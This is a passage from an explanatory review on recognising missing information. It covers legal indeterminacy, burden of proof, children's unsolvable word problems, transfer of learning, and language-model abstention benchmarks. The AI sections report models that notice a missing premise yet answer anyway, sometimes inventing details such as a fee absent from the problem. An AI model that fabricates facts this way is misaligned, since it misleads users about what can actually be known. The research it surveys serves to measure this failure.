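Critical legal studies, a left-wing movement that developed in American law schools in the 1970s, went much further than Hart. Yablon, in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, describes its members as denying that legal doctrine can ever compel a particular result.

One of their main arguments is that every rule has a counter-rule. Duncan Kennedy, a leading member, gave an example from contract law. Suppose a builder who has agreed to do a job for a fixed price demands $10,000 more halfway through, and the owner agrees. Under one rule, the owner needn't pay, because the builder has given nothing new in return. But a judge may find that they cancelled the old contract and made a new one, in which case the owner must pay. If both rules are available on the same facts,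 the law doesn't determine which one applies. The more radical members held that this is true of every case, so something other than law, usually politics, must decide each one.

Solum replies that this treats two situations as one. Let R be the set of all results a judge could conceivably order, and L the set of those the judge could reconcile with the legal materials as a whole.

| The law is | Definition | Example |
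|---|---|---|
| Determinate | L has exactly one member | Someone eats ice cream at home and is sued for it |
| Underdeterminate | L is smaller than R | The builder can win or lose, but a stranger can't collect the money |
| Indeterminate | L = R | The judge may order anything at all |

(Read literally, the second definition also covers determinate cases, since one result is fewer than all of them. Solum evidently means several results but not all.)

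The definition of determinacy has the same form as Gu and colleagues' condition for arithmetic, |F(c, q)| = 1, but adds legal materials to the facts. Solum then argues that a single easy case refutes the radical thesis, that there are many such cases, and that even the hardest cases are only underdeterminate. One critical scholar had argued that the constitutional minimum age of 35 for an American president might stand for maturity, which would make a precocious 34-year-old eligible. Solum answers that the reinterpreted rule would still exclude an immature eleven-year-old.

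Some radicals fell back on a general doubt about language: no rule can fully specify how it applies, so someone could always insist that a blue Mercedes is not a "motor vehicle" on Tuesdays. Solum grants that this is logically possible but says it makes no practical difference, because drivers and courts agree about what the traffic rules mean and correct anyone who departs from them. Pi still defends this doubt in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, offering what he presents as proofs that neither examples nor words can fix a legal rule. He concludes that any regularity in legal decisions must have causes outside the law.

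Ken Kress's *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989) defends the legal system against critics who call judges' power illegitimate. They had argued that this power is legitimate only if the law determines judges' decisions, and that the law doesn't. Kress doubts the first premise, since there may be good reasons to accept a court's authority even where the law leaves it a choice. He also argues against the claim that the law doesn't determine decisions. Like Solum, he says that easy cases are everywhere, and gives the example that writing his article's opening paragraph did not violate the antitrust laws.

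Leiter finds such examples unconvincing because anyone can make the law look clear by choosing situations that nobody would take to court. We learn very little about antitrust law from the fact that an opening paragraph doesn't violate it. He also thinks Solum makes too much of the difference between underdeterminate and indeterminate law. If the builder and the owner could each have won, the law didn't decide between them, and it doesn't help the loser that the judge couldn't have given the money to a stranger.

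Leiter is right about that if the question is whether the law justified the decision, but Solum's distinction is more useful for saying what is known about a case. A lawyer who can't predict who will win can still tell the owner that the builder won't get more than $10,000 plus interest and costs, just as someone who doesn't know how many pencils Ana has left can often say that she has at least one.

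### Reasons and causes

Lawyers can often predict how a court will decide, and both Solum and Kress treat this as evidence against radical indeterminacy. Leiter complains that discussions of prediction tend to confuse two claims. The law is *rationally* indeterminate if legitimate legal reasons don't justify a single outcome. It is *causally* indeterminate if those reasons aren't enough to explain why the judge reached the outcome.

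A biased judge may decide an easy case wrongly, so that the law justifies one outcome but something else causes another. A court's decision might also be entirely predictable when a statute has two equally good readings, because everybody knows the judges' politics. Joseph Singer, another critical scholar, relied on this possibility to argue that legal decisions can be predictable without being determined by legal argument. Solum objected that Singer never explained how politics could produce the result without working through the legal rules. The simpler explanation, he argued, is that judges consider what the law allows and choose among those outcomes.

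The American legal realists, who influenced the critical scholars, had made the more moderate claim that in most litigated cases, legal reasons do not justify a unique decision. Leiter (2024) defends a version of this claim in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis*. He argues that lawyers and judges accept conflicting ways of interpreting the same statute or precedent as equally legitimate, and that the resulting indeterminacy is clearest in appeals. If he is right, many interpretive gaps arise because the profession permits two methods that lead to different answers, rather than because the words are vague.

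### How often judges disagree

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to give many judges the same case. Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge did this in 1974 for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts. They sent 50 federal judges identical files on 20 convicted defendants and asked what sentences they would impose. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed even about whether to send the defendant to prison. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years in prison plus a $65,000 fine.

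Every judge had the same file, so different facts can't explain the spread in sentences. But the spread doesn't show how often the rules leave the *winner* of a case open. The law at the time gave these judges a wide range of permitted sentences, so two judges could have agreed on every point of law and still chosen sentences years apart. Even Dworkin, who defends the view that legal questions have right answers, uses sentencing as an example of a decision that the law openly leaves to the judge.

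Counting dissents in published decisions would come closer to measuring interpretive gaps, but it has a serious sampling problem. When the law is clear, the parties usually have little reason to fight, so the disputes that reach court are unusually uncertain, and those that go to appeal are even more so. Leiter discusses this as the selection hypothesis. Judges on a supreme court may therefore dissent often even if most legal questions are easy. There is no obvious neutral sample to use instead. As Solum notes, one would first have to decide whether a claim so weak that nobody would bring it counts as a case.

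The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* describes the best social-scientific models of judges' decisions as only slightly better than coin tosses. Judges may also disagree about whether facts and rules leave anything open. According to *Constitutional Interpretation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the divisions on the US Supreme Court are fundamentally disputes about how determinate legal texts are.

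Judges may split on a question that the law settles, because some of them are wrong, and they may all agree on a question that the law leaves open. Using their votes to label legal questions as answerable or unanswerable can therefore produce both kinds of error.

### Deciding when a fact stays missing

Legal systems have elaborate rules for dealing with missing facts. Suppose Nadia slips on oil in a supermarket, breaks her wrist and sues. A legal claim has *elements*, the separate things a claimant must establish to win. Under the traditional American approach, Nadia must establish roughly that the floor was dangerous, that the supermarket knew about the oil or should have found it in time, that the oil made her fall, and that she was hurt.

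She can easily prove all of these except the second. Nobody noticed the oil before she fell, and no camera covered the aisle. The oil might have been there for an hour, in which case the staff should have found it, or for ten seconds, in which case they couldn't have.

The evidence doesn't show how long the oil had been there, but the judge can still decide who wins. Nadia has the *burden of proof* on every element, so she loses if the evidence leaves any of them in doubt. She hasn't shown that the spill was old, and the judge doesn't have to find that it was recent. In 1901, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled this way against a man who had slipped on a banana skin on a railway platform and couldn't show that it had been there for more than a minute.

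A different rule could reverse the result even when the same fact was missing. In a case the English Court of Appeal decided in 1976, a woman had slipped on yoghurt in a supermarket, and she too had no evidence of how long it had been there. The court held that the shop had to explain how the accident could have happened without carelessness on its part. The shop couldn't, so she won.

The *standard of proof* sets how much doubt a court can accept. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that each element is more likely than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The same reasoning applies to a doctor's treatment threshold. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11,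 or about 91%. But courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt.

A *presumption* lets a court infer a fact it doesn't know from one it does. For example, many legal systems presume that someone missing for seven years without word is dead. The other side can usually defeat a presumption with evidence, such as a recent photograph of the missing person.

Courts need such rules because they usually have to decide the cases before them. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge can be prosecuted for refusing to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or inadequate. A court can adjourn to hear more evidence or turn away a dispute it has no authority to decide. Otherwise it must eventually rule, and dismissing Nadia's claim is a ruling in the supermarket's favour.

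The burden of proof normally applies only to facts. If the question is whether a skateboard is a vehicle, neither side loses merely for failing to prove its reading, and the judge has to choose one. Some default rules do cover interpretation, as did the one Dworkin imagined for sacrilegious contracts. For example, American courts sometimes resolve a serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

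### What an adviser can do instead

Nadia's lawyer is in a different position when Nadia first describes the accident. If she doesn't mention how long the oil had been there, the lawyer shouldn't tell her that she will lose. The lawyer should ask whether there were footprints or trolley tracks in the oil, which would suggest that it had been there for some time, and should request the cleaning records before anyone throws them away. Until the answers come in, the best advice is that she probably has a good claim if the oil had been there for half an hour, and a poor one under the American rule if nobody can show that it had.

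A written summary of Nadia's case that leaves out the age of the spill may still be complete, depending on why the age is missing. If the trial is over and no evidence of the age turned up, the summary is enough to decide the case. If Nadia hasn't mentioned the age yet, someone needs to ask her. A person who asks a language model about a legal problem is usually in the second situation.

Asking the client helps much less with an interpretive gap. If a skateboarder wants to know whether the park rule applies, it's still worth asking whether the board has a motor, but the skateboarder can't tell a lawyer what "vehicle" means. The lawyer can look for earlier decisions, estimate how the local court would read the rule, or suggest carrying the board through the park.

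## Whether people carry the skill from one field to another

Nadia's lawyer asks about footprints in the oil because the age of the spill matters in law. Someone who had practised only on word problems might habitually look for gaps and still not think of that one. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how far learning in one subject improves performance in another, an effect they call *transfer*. The question is complicated here because many people don't reliably notice missing information even in arithmetic.

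### How old is the captain?

In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?*, a team at IREM de Grenoble (1980), an institute for research on mathematics teaching, gave 97 French schoolchildren aged about seven to nine this problem: "A boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Of the 97, 76 worked out an age from the two numbers. The team then wrote similar problems for 13 classes and added the question "What do you think of this problem?" Of 171 younger pupils, 143 gave an age, and only 16 of those expressed any doubt. Of 118 pupils in the last two years of primary school, 36 gave an age and 74 said that nobody could answer.

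The children put some thought into their answers. One girl had to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. She said that adding gave 130 and subtracting gave 120, both rather big, while dividing gave 25. She used what she knew about people's ages to choose the operation, but not to question the problem. An adult told a boy that he had ten red pencils in his left pocket and asked how old he was. The boy answered 20. When the adult pointed out that the boy knew this was wrong, he said it was the adult's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

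One class of 28 pupils tried two of the problems in a row. In the first, 36 sheep are on a boat, 10 fall into the water, and the question is the captain's age. In the second, a classroom has seven rows of four tables, and the question is the teacher's age. Nine pupils said they couldn't solve the sheep problem but then answered that the teacher was 28. One of them, Peter, thought the classroom problem was "less stupid". He had objected to the jump from sheep to a captain, whereas a teacher belongs in a classroom. These pupils had probably noticed that the sheep story was odd but not that a fact was missing, so what they noticed didn't help them with the second problem a few minutes later.

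The captain problem is an extreme case, because nothing in the story relates to age. Jiménez and Verschaffel (2014), in *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, used a problem much closer to the one about pencils. Maria has 13 euros, and a friend gives her 7 to pay for a circus ticket. How much money does the friend have now? Jiménez and Verschaffel interviewed 300 Spanish pupils individually, 50 from each of six grades. Only 18% said that a number was missing, with 2% doing so in first grade and 34% in sixth. More of the same pupils, 57%, solved a problem that included an unnecessary number.

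Most of the wrong answers came from combining 13 and 7. But about 39 children noticed that the friend's starting amount was missing and then made one up. One decided that she must have started with 7 euros, since otherwise the problem would have included that information. Another 55 gave the correct response, so of the 94 or so who noticed the missing amount, about four in ten gave an answer anyway. This gap between noticing missing information and declining to answer resembles the one that Gu and colleagues describe in reasoning models.

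### The unwritten rules of school exercises

The child who settled on 7 euros was reasoning sensibly, because school problems nearly always contain everything the solver needs. If a problem doesn't mention an amount, the solver can probably do without it.

Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure (1994) studied this kind of thinking in 75 Flemish fifth-graders, using ten ordinary word problems and ten that the obvious calculation doesn't properly solve. In one of the problematic items, pupils were asked how far apart Bruce and Alice live if Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8 kilometres from the same school. Without the directions, the distance could be anything from 9 to 25 kilometres. About 5% of pupils pointed out that there was more than one possible answer. Across the ten problematic items, 17% of responses showed any sign of realistic thinking, including routine answers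 accompanied by a sensible comment. *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, by De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, lists replications in six countries.

They attribute this to unwritten rules that pupils follow: every problem has a solution, the solution is one exact number, the text contains all the necessary information, and the calculation almost certainly uses every number in it. Textbooks rarely break these rules. Jiménez and Verschaffel cite an analysis of books from three Spanish publishers, in which 0.6% to 3.1% of problems had missing or superfluous information. Teachers may reinforce the rules too. When 332 student teachers marked sample answers to problems like the one about Bruce and Alice, they accepted unrealistic answers as correct 56% of the time and realistic ones only 47%.

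De Corte and colleagues concede that they have little direct evidence that pupils hold these beliefs, apart from some interviews. In one, a 13-year-old said of everyday facts, "I know all these things, but I would never think to include them". It is also unclear whether more schooling makes the habit worse. Older pupils in Grenoble did much better than younger ones, but a German study by Radatz found that the share of children who tried to solve such problems rose from 10% in kindergarten to 60% in fourth grade. The Colorado Department of Education also describes the research on age as mixed.

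Puchalska and Semadeni found that most of the children who correctly called a problem unsolvable also believed that the teacher or a better pupil could solve it. These children blamed their own ability rather than the missing information.

In three studies, researchers told some pupils beforehand that certain problems might be unsolvable and invited them to mark these and explain what was wrong. De Corte and colleagues describe the effects as weak at best.

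Changing the setting had a larger effect. DeFranco and Curcio asked how many 40-seat buses 328 people need. The division gives 8.2, so the sensible answer is nine. On a written test, 2 of 20 children gave a sensible answer. When the children had to telephone to order minivans for a party, 16 of 20 did. The bus problem isn't missing any facts, so this isn't direct evidence about spotting missing information, but it shows that children can have the relevant knowledge and not use it in a mathematics test. A child who fails the circus problem might still notice a missing amount when real money is involved.

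Some pupils use outside knowledge even during an exam. Newsweek reported that when a Chinese school district reused the captain problem, one fifth-grader replied that the captain must be at least 18, because the law doesn't let minors operate a vessel. Like the answer "at least one pencil is left", this is as much as anyone can conclude, and the pupil needed a fact about the law to reach it.

Longer teaching seems to work better than a warning. In *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School*, Verschaffel and De Corte describe an experiment in which one fifth-grade class spent five units of about two and a half hours each on realistic problems. The pupils worked in groups and discussed what counts as a good problem and a good answer. Compared with two classes that followed the usual curriculum, they became more inclined to think about the situation a problem describes.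 A German replication had similar results. However, one class is a small sample, and the tests were about mathematics.

### Near and far transfer

Carrying a skill from a problem about missing pencils to a similar one about missing marbles is *near transfer*, while carrying it to a patient with chest pain is *far transfer*. Schools once defended teaching Latin and arithmetic by saying that these subjects trained the mind for everything else. The psychologist William James ridiculed this idea, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* recounts, and Edward Thorndike tested it. He found that practice at estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape helped people little with different rectangles. He concluded that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities".

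Psychologists still disagree about how much skills carry over. In 1993, Douglas Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs. In 1998, Diane Halpern wrote that numerous studies had shown that people can learn critical thinking in ways that carry over to new situations. Others go further and say that transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* mentions this view alongside the sceptical ones.

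Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the two sides often compare different things. They distinguish nine ways tests of transfer can differ. Three concern what the person has learned: the type of skill, the type of improvement, and how much the person has to remember without a prompt. The other six concern the context, which can change in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting or medium.

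A hospital ward differs from an arithmetic lesson on all six dimensions. The subject is medicine, the doctor may have left school twenty years ago, the purpose is to treat someone, colleagues are involved, and much of the information comes from conversation and scans. If medical students instead practise on word problems and, later the same day, read a written case with a missing blood test, little changes except the subject. Even a large improvement on that case wouldn't show whether the students would do better on a ward. For this reason, Barnett and Ceci reject a single estimate of how much far transfer occurs. They think the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but that researchers haven't tested many of the conditions that matter most.

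### Teaching a general rule

*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) provides the best-known evidence that people can learn an abstract rule and use it widely. The researchers taught people the law of large numbers, by which a larger random sample is a better guide to its population. Applying this law is fairly close to spotting missing information, because the learner has to recognise when there is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

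The 347 participants were adults and high-school students from New Jersey. Some read about the rule and watched an experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn, some studied three worked examples, and some did both. The rest received either a one-sentence definition or no training. Everyone then answered questions about everyday situations. Fifteen of the questions called for the rule. Some of these were obviously about chance, such as slot machines; some were about measurable things, such as car repairs or sports results; and some were about personal judgements, such as which college a student would like.

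| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas | Share of those that used them well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule only | 56% | 67% |
| Examples only | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% |

The worked examples were all about measurable things, but the people who studied them improved about as much on problems about chance and personal judgements as on problems like the examples, so their learning wasn't tied to one subject.

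Whether people thought of statistics still depended heavily on the subject. They thought of it in 75% of answers about chance, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about personal judgements. Once they had thought of it, they used it about equally well for all three. The biology-teaching review *Transfer* draws the same distinction between failing to see that an idea applies and failing to apply it. If missing information works the same way, trained people would handle a gap well once they suspected one, but would often fail to suspect one in an unfamiliar subject.

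Fong and colleagues made it easier to see that the rule applied by telling the trained groups that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. They also tested people straight after the training. A further experiment partly addresses these concerns, since it found benefits from a statistics course even when people were tested outside the course. However, Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, gave similar training and found that it eliminated bias only in people's written justifications, so people may learn to give better reasons without making better choices.

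### What graduate students learn

Professional training lasts much longer than a laboratory session. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested students at the University of Michigan at the start of graduate school and again two years later. In the statistical and methodological questions, students had to judge, for example, whether a 35% rise in sightings of bald eagles meant that there were more eagles. A good answer would be to check whether sightings of other birds had also risen, since there might have been more birdwatchers.

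Conditional reasoning means reasoning about rules of the form "if p, then q". In the standard test, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The test-taker must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only these could show that the rule is false.

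The card test resembles judging missing information because every card hides a fact, and the solver must decide which hidden facts matter. The letter behind the 4 is unknown but irrelevant, as is a missing diabetes entry for a patient whose earlier stroke already puts them in the high-risk group.

| Field | Students tested twice | Statistical and methodological reasoning | Conditional reasoning |
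|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | Improved | Improved |
| Medicine | 87 | Improved | Improved |
| Law | 77 | No significant change | Improved |
| Chemistry | 18 | No significant change | No significant change |

Lehman and colleagues conclude that each field teaches the kinds of reasoning it uses. Psychologists and doctors deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects, so they learn to worry about small samples and missing comparison groups. Lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, which have the same logical form as the card rule. Practice with the test doesn't seem to explain the gains, because separate groups of medical and law students who took it twice within a short period didn't improve.

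The results for conditional reasoning are weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers compared separate groups of first-year and third-year students, none of the improvements in conditional reasoning was statistically significant. The amount students improved also did not differ significantly between the four fields, so the contrast between law and chemistry could be due to chance. The differences between fields in statistical reasoning, however, were significant.

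The way people learn a rule also seems to matter. Only about 20% of people solve the original card problem, but about 60% solve a version in which someone must meet a condition before taking an action. In earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an entire logic course didn't improve performance on such problems, but brief instruction about obligations did. A lesson on missing premises might therefore help more if it covered ideas such as permission or cause rather than only equations.

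All this is evidence of transfer from a profession to everyday puzzles, but a person who practises on word problems would need the skill to transfer from puzzles to a profession. In *Legal Reasoning*, Spellman and Schauer (2012) also treat it as an open question whether lawyers and judges reason differently from people without legal training.

### Doctors who are good at one case and poor at the next

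Even within medicine, skill doesn't always carry over. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed experienced doctors working through simulated cases. Doctors whose colleagues regarded them as outstanding diagnosticians didn't do consistently better than the others. Nearly all the doctors formed a few hypotheses early and then looked for information to test them. How well a doctor did on one case was a poor predictor of how well they did on another.

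A doctor might ask all the right questions about chest pain but miss an equally important one about a swollen joint. Researchers call this *case specificity* and usually explain it by saying that diagnosis depends mainly on knowledge of the particular disease. That explanation fits Al Essa and colleagues' view that knowledge of similar diseases protects doctors from misleading details.

But knowledge of diseases can't be the whole explanation. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How Specific Is Case Specificity?*, analysed results from a Canadian licensing examination and found that much of the inconsistency arose between questions about the same case. A single case is also a very short test. Suppose doctors' scores on any two cases have a correlation of 0.2, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. By the standard formula for longer tests, their averages over 20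 cases would have a correlation of 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.83, with their averages over another 20. Some doctors could therefore be reliably better than others even though a single case is a poor guide to which ones.

Those doctors may simply know more medicine. That possibility also complicates the argument about general critical-thinking skills. The question "What else could change the answer?" is useful in any subject and easy to teach, but a doctor who doesn't know that a clot in the lung can cause sharp chest pain won't think to look for one, however often they ask it. A general habit of looking for gaps is most likely to help people who already have the relevant knowledge but aren't using it, like the children who could order minivans but couldn't answer the bus problem.

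### Adults who know that a question may have no answer

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how well adults recognise unanswerable questions, as a baseline for their work on training models. They recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person answered six questions from a pool of 24, half of them school mathematics and half common sense. Each unanswerable mathematics problem had one number removed. Participants decided whether each question was answerable, then typed the answer or explained why there wasn't one.

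The analysis gives a 96% probability that the adult participants recognised unanswerable questions better than chance. However, they more often mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one than the reverse, and this difference came from the mathematics problems. The tendency seems to be a milder form of the children's habit, and it appeared even though the researchers had told participants that some questions had no definite answer, shown them an example of each kind and kept a reminder on the screen.

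Participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The estimated difference was about 3%, although the data don't rule out one of nearly 20%. In mathematics alone, complete problems may have taken slightly longer, which would make sense if people stop working once they find a gap. Consistent with this, hard complete problems took longer than incomplete ones, but difficulty made no clear difference to how long incomplete problems took. These times include typing, so they only roughly measure thinking time.

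Accuracy didn't differ clearly between mathematics and common sense, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large difference in either direction, so this isn't good evidence of one general skill. The unanswerable common-sense questions also had different defects, namely false premises, unclear intentions and answers that nobody knows. Each person saw only three questions of each kind, so the experiment can't show whether people who notice missing numbers also notice other problems.

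Some of the mistakes were reasonable guesses about what the question meant. For instance, a person asked who the prime minister is might name their own country's. Such an assumption is usually right in conversation, but a doctor who filled gaps in a patient's history by assuming the most usual answer would sometimes do serious harm.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

There appears to be no published study in which researchers taught people to spot missing premises and then tested them on clinical or legal cases. A simple design would have one group practise on incomplete word problems while another spent the same time on ordinary ones. The training should include questions that can be answered despite missing information, such as "Is at least one pencil left?", so that people don't just learn to abstain whenever something is unstated. Fong and colleagues took a similar precaution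 by including problems with large but biased samples, where it would be wrong to complain that the sample was too small.

The clinical test could use patients with an incomplete CHADS₂ stroke-risk score. Half the participants would see the scoring table and half would rely on what they knew. If training helped only those with the table, they would have learned to judge a gap but would still need the table to find it. A legal test could supply the rule about vehicles in the park. Participants should ask whether an unspecified scooter has a motor. They should also recognise that more facts about a fully described skateboard won't settle whether it counts as a vehicle.

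The evidence from Fong and colleagues suggests that some improvement is likely when participants are given the table or rule and told that information may be missing. Case specificity is a reason to expect much less improvement when they have to supply the medical or legal knowledge themselves. The studies of word problems provide no evidence on whether people would learn when to act despite missing information. A student can leave the problem about Ana's pencils unanswered until somebody finds out how many are in a box, so practising on such problems gives no experience of deciding whether a 40% probability of disease is high enough to justify treatment.

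## How the same models score on formal and open questions

Researchers have given the same language models incomplete questions from mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. These tests are a rough substitute for the missing experiment on people. The mathematical tests show the most about how models fail.

### Deleting a number

Fan and colleagues built four sets of mathematical questions that lack a premise. Fifty ask for the value of a formula with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Another 300 pair a story with a question from a different story. A further 582 are school problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, with one number deleted. The last 58 are competition problems with a necessary condition removed. They gave the questions to models from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing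 fact.

| Model | Undefined formula | Swapped question | School problem, number deleted | Competition problem, condition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44% | 98% | 44% | 15% |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 57% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 96% | 47% | 15% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 76% | 93% | 24% | 12% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 78% | 99% | 56% | 31% |

The first two rows compare Qwen2.5-32B with s1.1, which is the same model after further training on long written reasoning. s1.1 abstained much less on three of the four sets and wrote far more. On the school problems, Qwen2.5 used about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a complete problem and 220 for an incomplete one, while s1.1 used about 1,900 and 5,000.

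Most of the other reasoning models also wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. Fan and colleagues found that these models often identified the gap early, but then kept returning to the question and generating guesses about what the user meant. Fan and colleagues also write that people are often immune to this failure, which is hard to reconcile with the children in Grenoble who calculated the captain's age from a problem that gave no way to determine it.

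Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect, since o1 did better than GPT-4o on all four sets. The type of gap mattered at least as much as the type of model. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, caught 84% of the swapped questions but only 6% of the undefined formulas. Gemini 1.5, which isn't a reasoning model, caught 99% and 20%. A model can catch a swapped question without doing any arithmetic, as in the example of Paco's cookies. Anyone using scores on incomplete math problems to predict medical performance would therefore need to specify the type of gap.

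### Choosing the one useful question

A model could learn to report that information is missing without being able to identify what is missing. QuestBench, the test by Li, Kim and Wang that separates ambiguity from missing premises, checks for this. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it from a list. For Ana's pencils, the right question would be how many are in a box, and a wrong one would be what the pencils cost.

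The leading models of early 2025 did well on school arithmetic, but they chose the right question only 40 to 50% of the time on logic puzzles and on planning problems with a partly unknown starting position. They often failed to find the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. In the planning problems, they also rarely chose "not sure" when it was available. All of these problems are formal and have provable answers, so the vagueness of real-life problems can't explain the drop from arithmetic to logic.

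### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Yi Liu and colleagues examined what models do between noticing that information is missing and answering. They gave five small open reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Depending on the model, 18 to 52% of the replies were correct abstentions. In another 17 to 29%, the model invented a missing detail, such as a handling charge of $9.99 that was not in the problem. The remaining 31 to 54% reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion.

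The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly answered "I don't know" at least once in 53 to 85% of the attempts that had never finished and in 19 to 47% of those that had ended in an invented answer.

These figures probably overstate how much the models knew, because a long attempt has many interruptions and a single "I don't know" is enough for it to count. Averaged over all interruptions, "I don't know" came up 10 to 28% of the time in unfinished attempts, 6 to 37% in attempts that ended in an invented answer, and 70 to 87% in attempts that ended in a correct abstention. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and 81 to 99% of the explanations were right. But this request revealed that there was a flaw, and finding a gap after being told it exists is a weaker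 ability than detecting it unprompted.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench is the broadest comparison across subjects. Kirichenko and colleagues chose or adapted 20 datasets from a shortlist of 82, which gave them more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. The unanswerable questions may lack a needed fact, contain a false premise, be unclear in intent, have no known answer, have no objective answer, or have an answer that may have changed since the model was trained. The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are all far behind the best available now, so their scores are better read as a record of past performance than as a guide to current models.

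Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a small set of questions on topics including future events and unsolved problems, to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. No model was best on every set. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average recall, at 71%, ahead of GPT-4o at 69%.

Making models larger barely helped. Llama 3.1's average recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. The relationship between accuracy and abstention varied by dataset. Models that solved more of the complete GSM8K problems also abstained more on the incomplete ones, but on questions about recent events the more accurate models abstained less.

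The best-known finding is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This comes from two pairs of models:

| Before reasoning training | After | Average recall before | Average recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | s1.1-32B | 71% | 43% |

The models' abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24. In relative terms, they abstained about 30% and 39% less often, so "24%" slightly understates the effect. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science sets, where such training is supposed to help most. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its answers to complete problems improved while its abstention stayed flat or worsened.

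Two pairs are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning, however. The reasoning model o1 averaged 66%, the same as Llama 3.3. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open series of models published at each stage of training. Its final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, lowered average recall by only one or two points. The large falls may come more from training on examples of long reasoning than from checkable rewards.

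The scores also depend on the automated judge, a small Llama model. Its accuracy against human labels was 88%, but it missed about one abstention in six. None of the human-labelled replies came from the mathematics and science sets, so its accuracy there is less certain. A bigger concern is that the judge's instructions include the correct label for each question, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relied on that label, every model would look better than it is.

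### One model on arithmetic and on medicine

Averages can't show whether a model that handles incomplete mathematics also handles incomplete medicine. For that, one needs scores for the same model on separate datasets. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests associated with the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the tests of Kirichenko and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, with at most 100 questions from each set. Some of the results were:

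| Dataset | What is wrong with the question | Format | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | The story before a school mathematics question is gone | Open | 91% |
| UMWP | Someone has altered a mathematics word problem so that it has no answer | Open | 57% |
| MMLU mathematics | The text before a harder mathematics question is gone | Multiple choice | 51% |
| GPQA | The text before an advanced science question is gone | Multiple choice | 58% |
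| MediQ | Everything about the patient is gone | Multiple choice | 37% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't contain the answer | Open | 76% |
| Known Unknowns | Nobody knows the answer | Open | 91% |

The table gives no single mathematics score to compare with the medical one, because the three mathematics sets differ from one another by up to 40 points. The skill seems to drop sharply from arithmetic to medicine when GSM8K is compared with MediQ, but the difference between MMLU mathematics and MediQ is only 14 points, which is well within the noise. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65% on MMLU mathematics when Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similarly small sample, and 51% in the repeat, which is also a difference of 14 points.

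The MediQ result is also odd, because these questions don't describe a patient. A model doesn't need medical knowledge to see that it can't choose a treatment without one. Failing to abstain suggests a habit of answering exam questions, much like the children's belief that every problem has a solution. It is weak evidence of whether the model could find a subtle gap in a realistic case.

### Labels, formats and instructions

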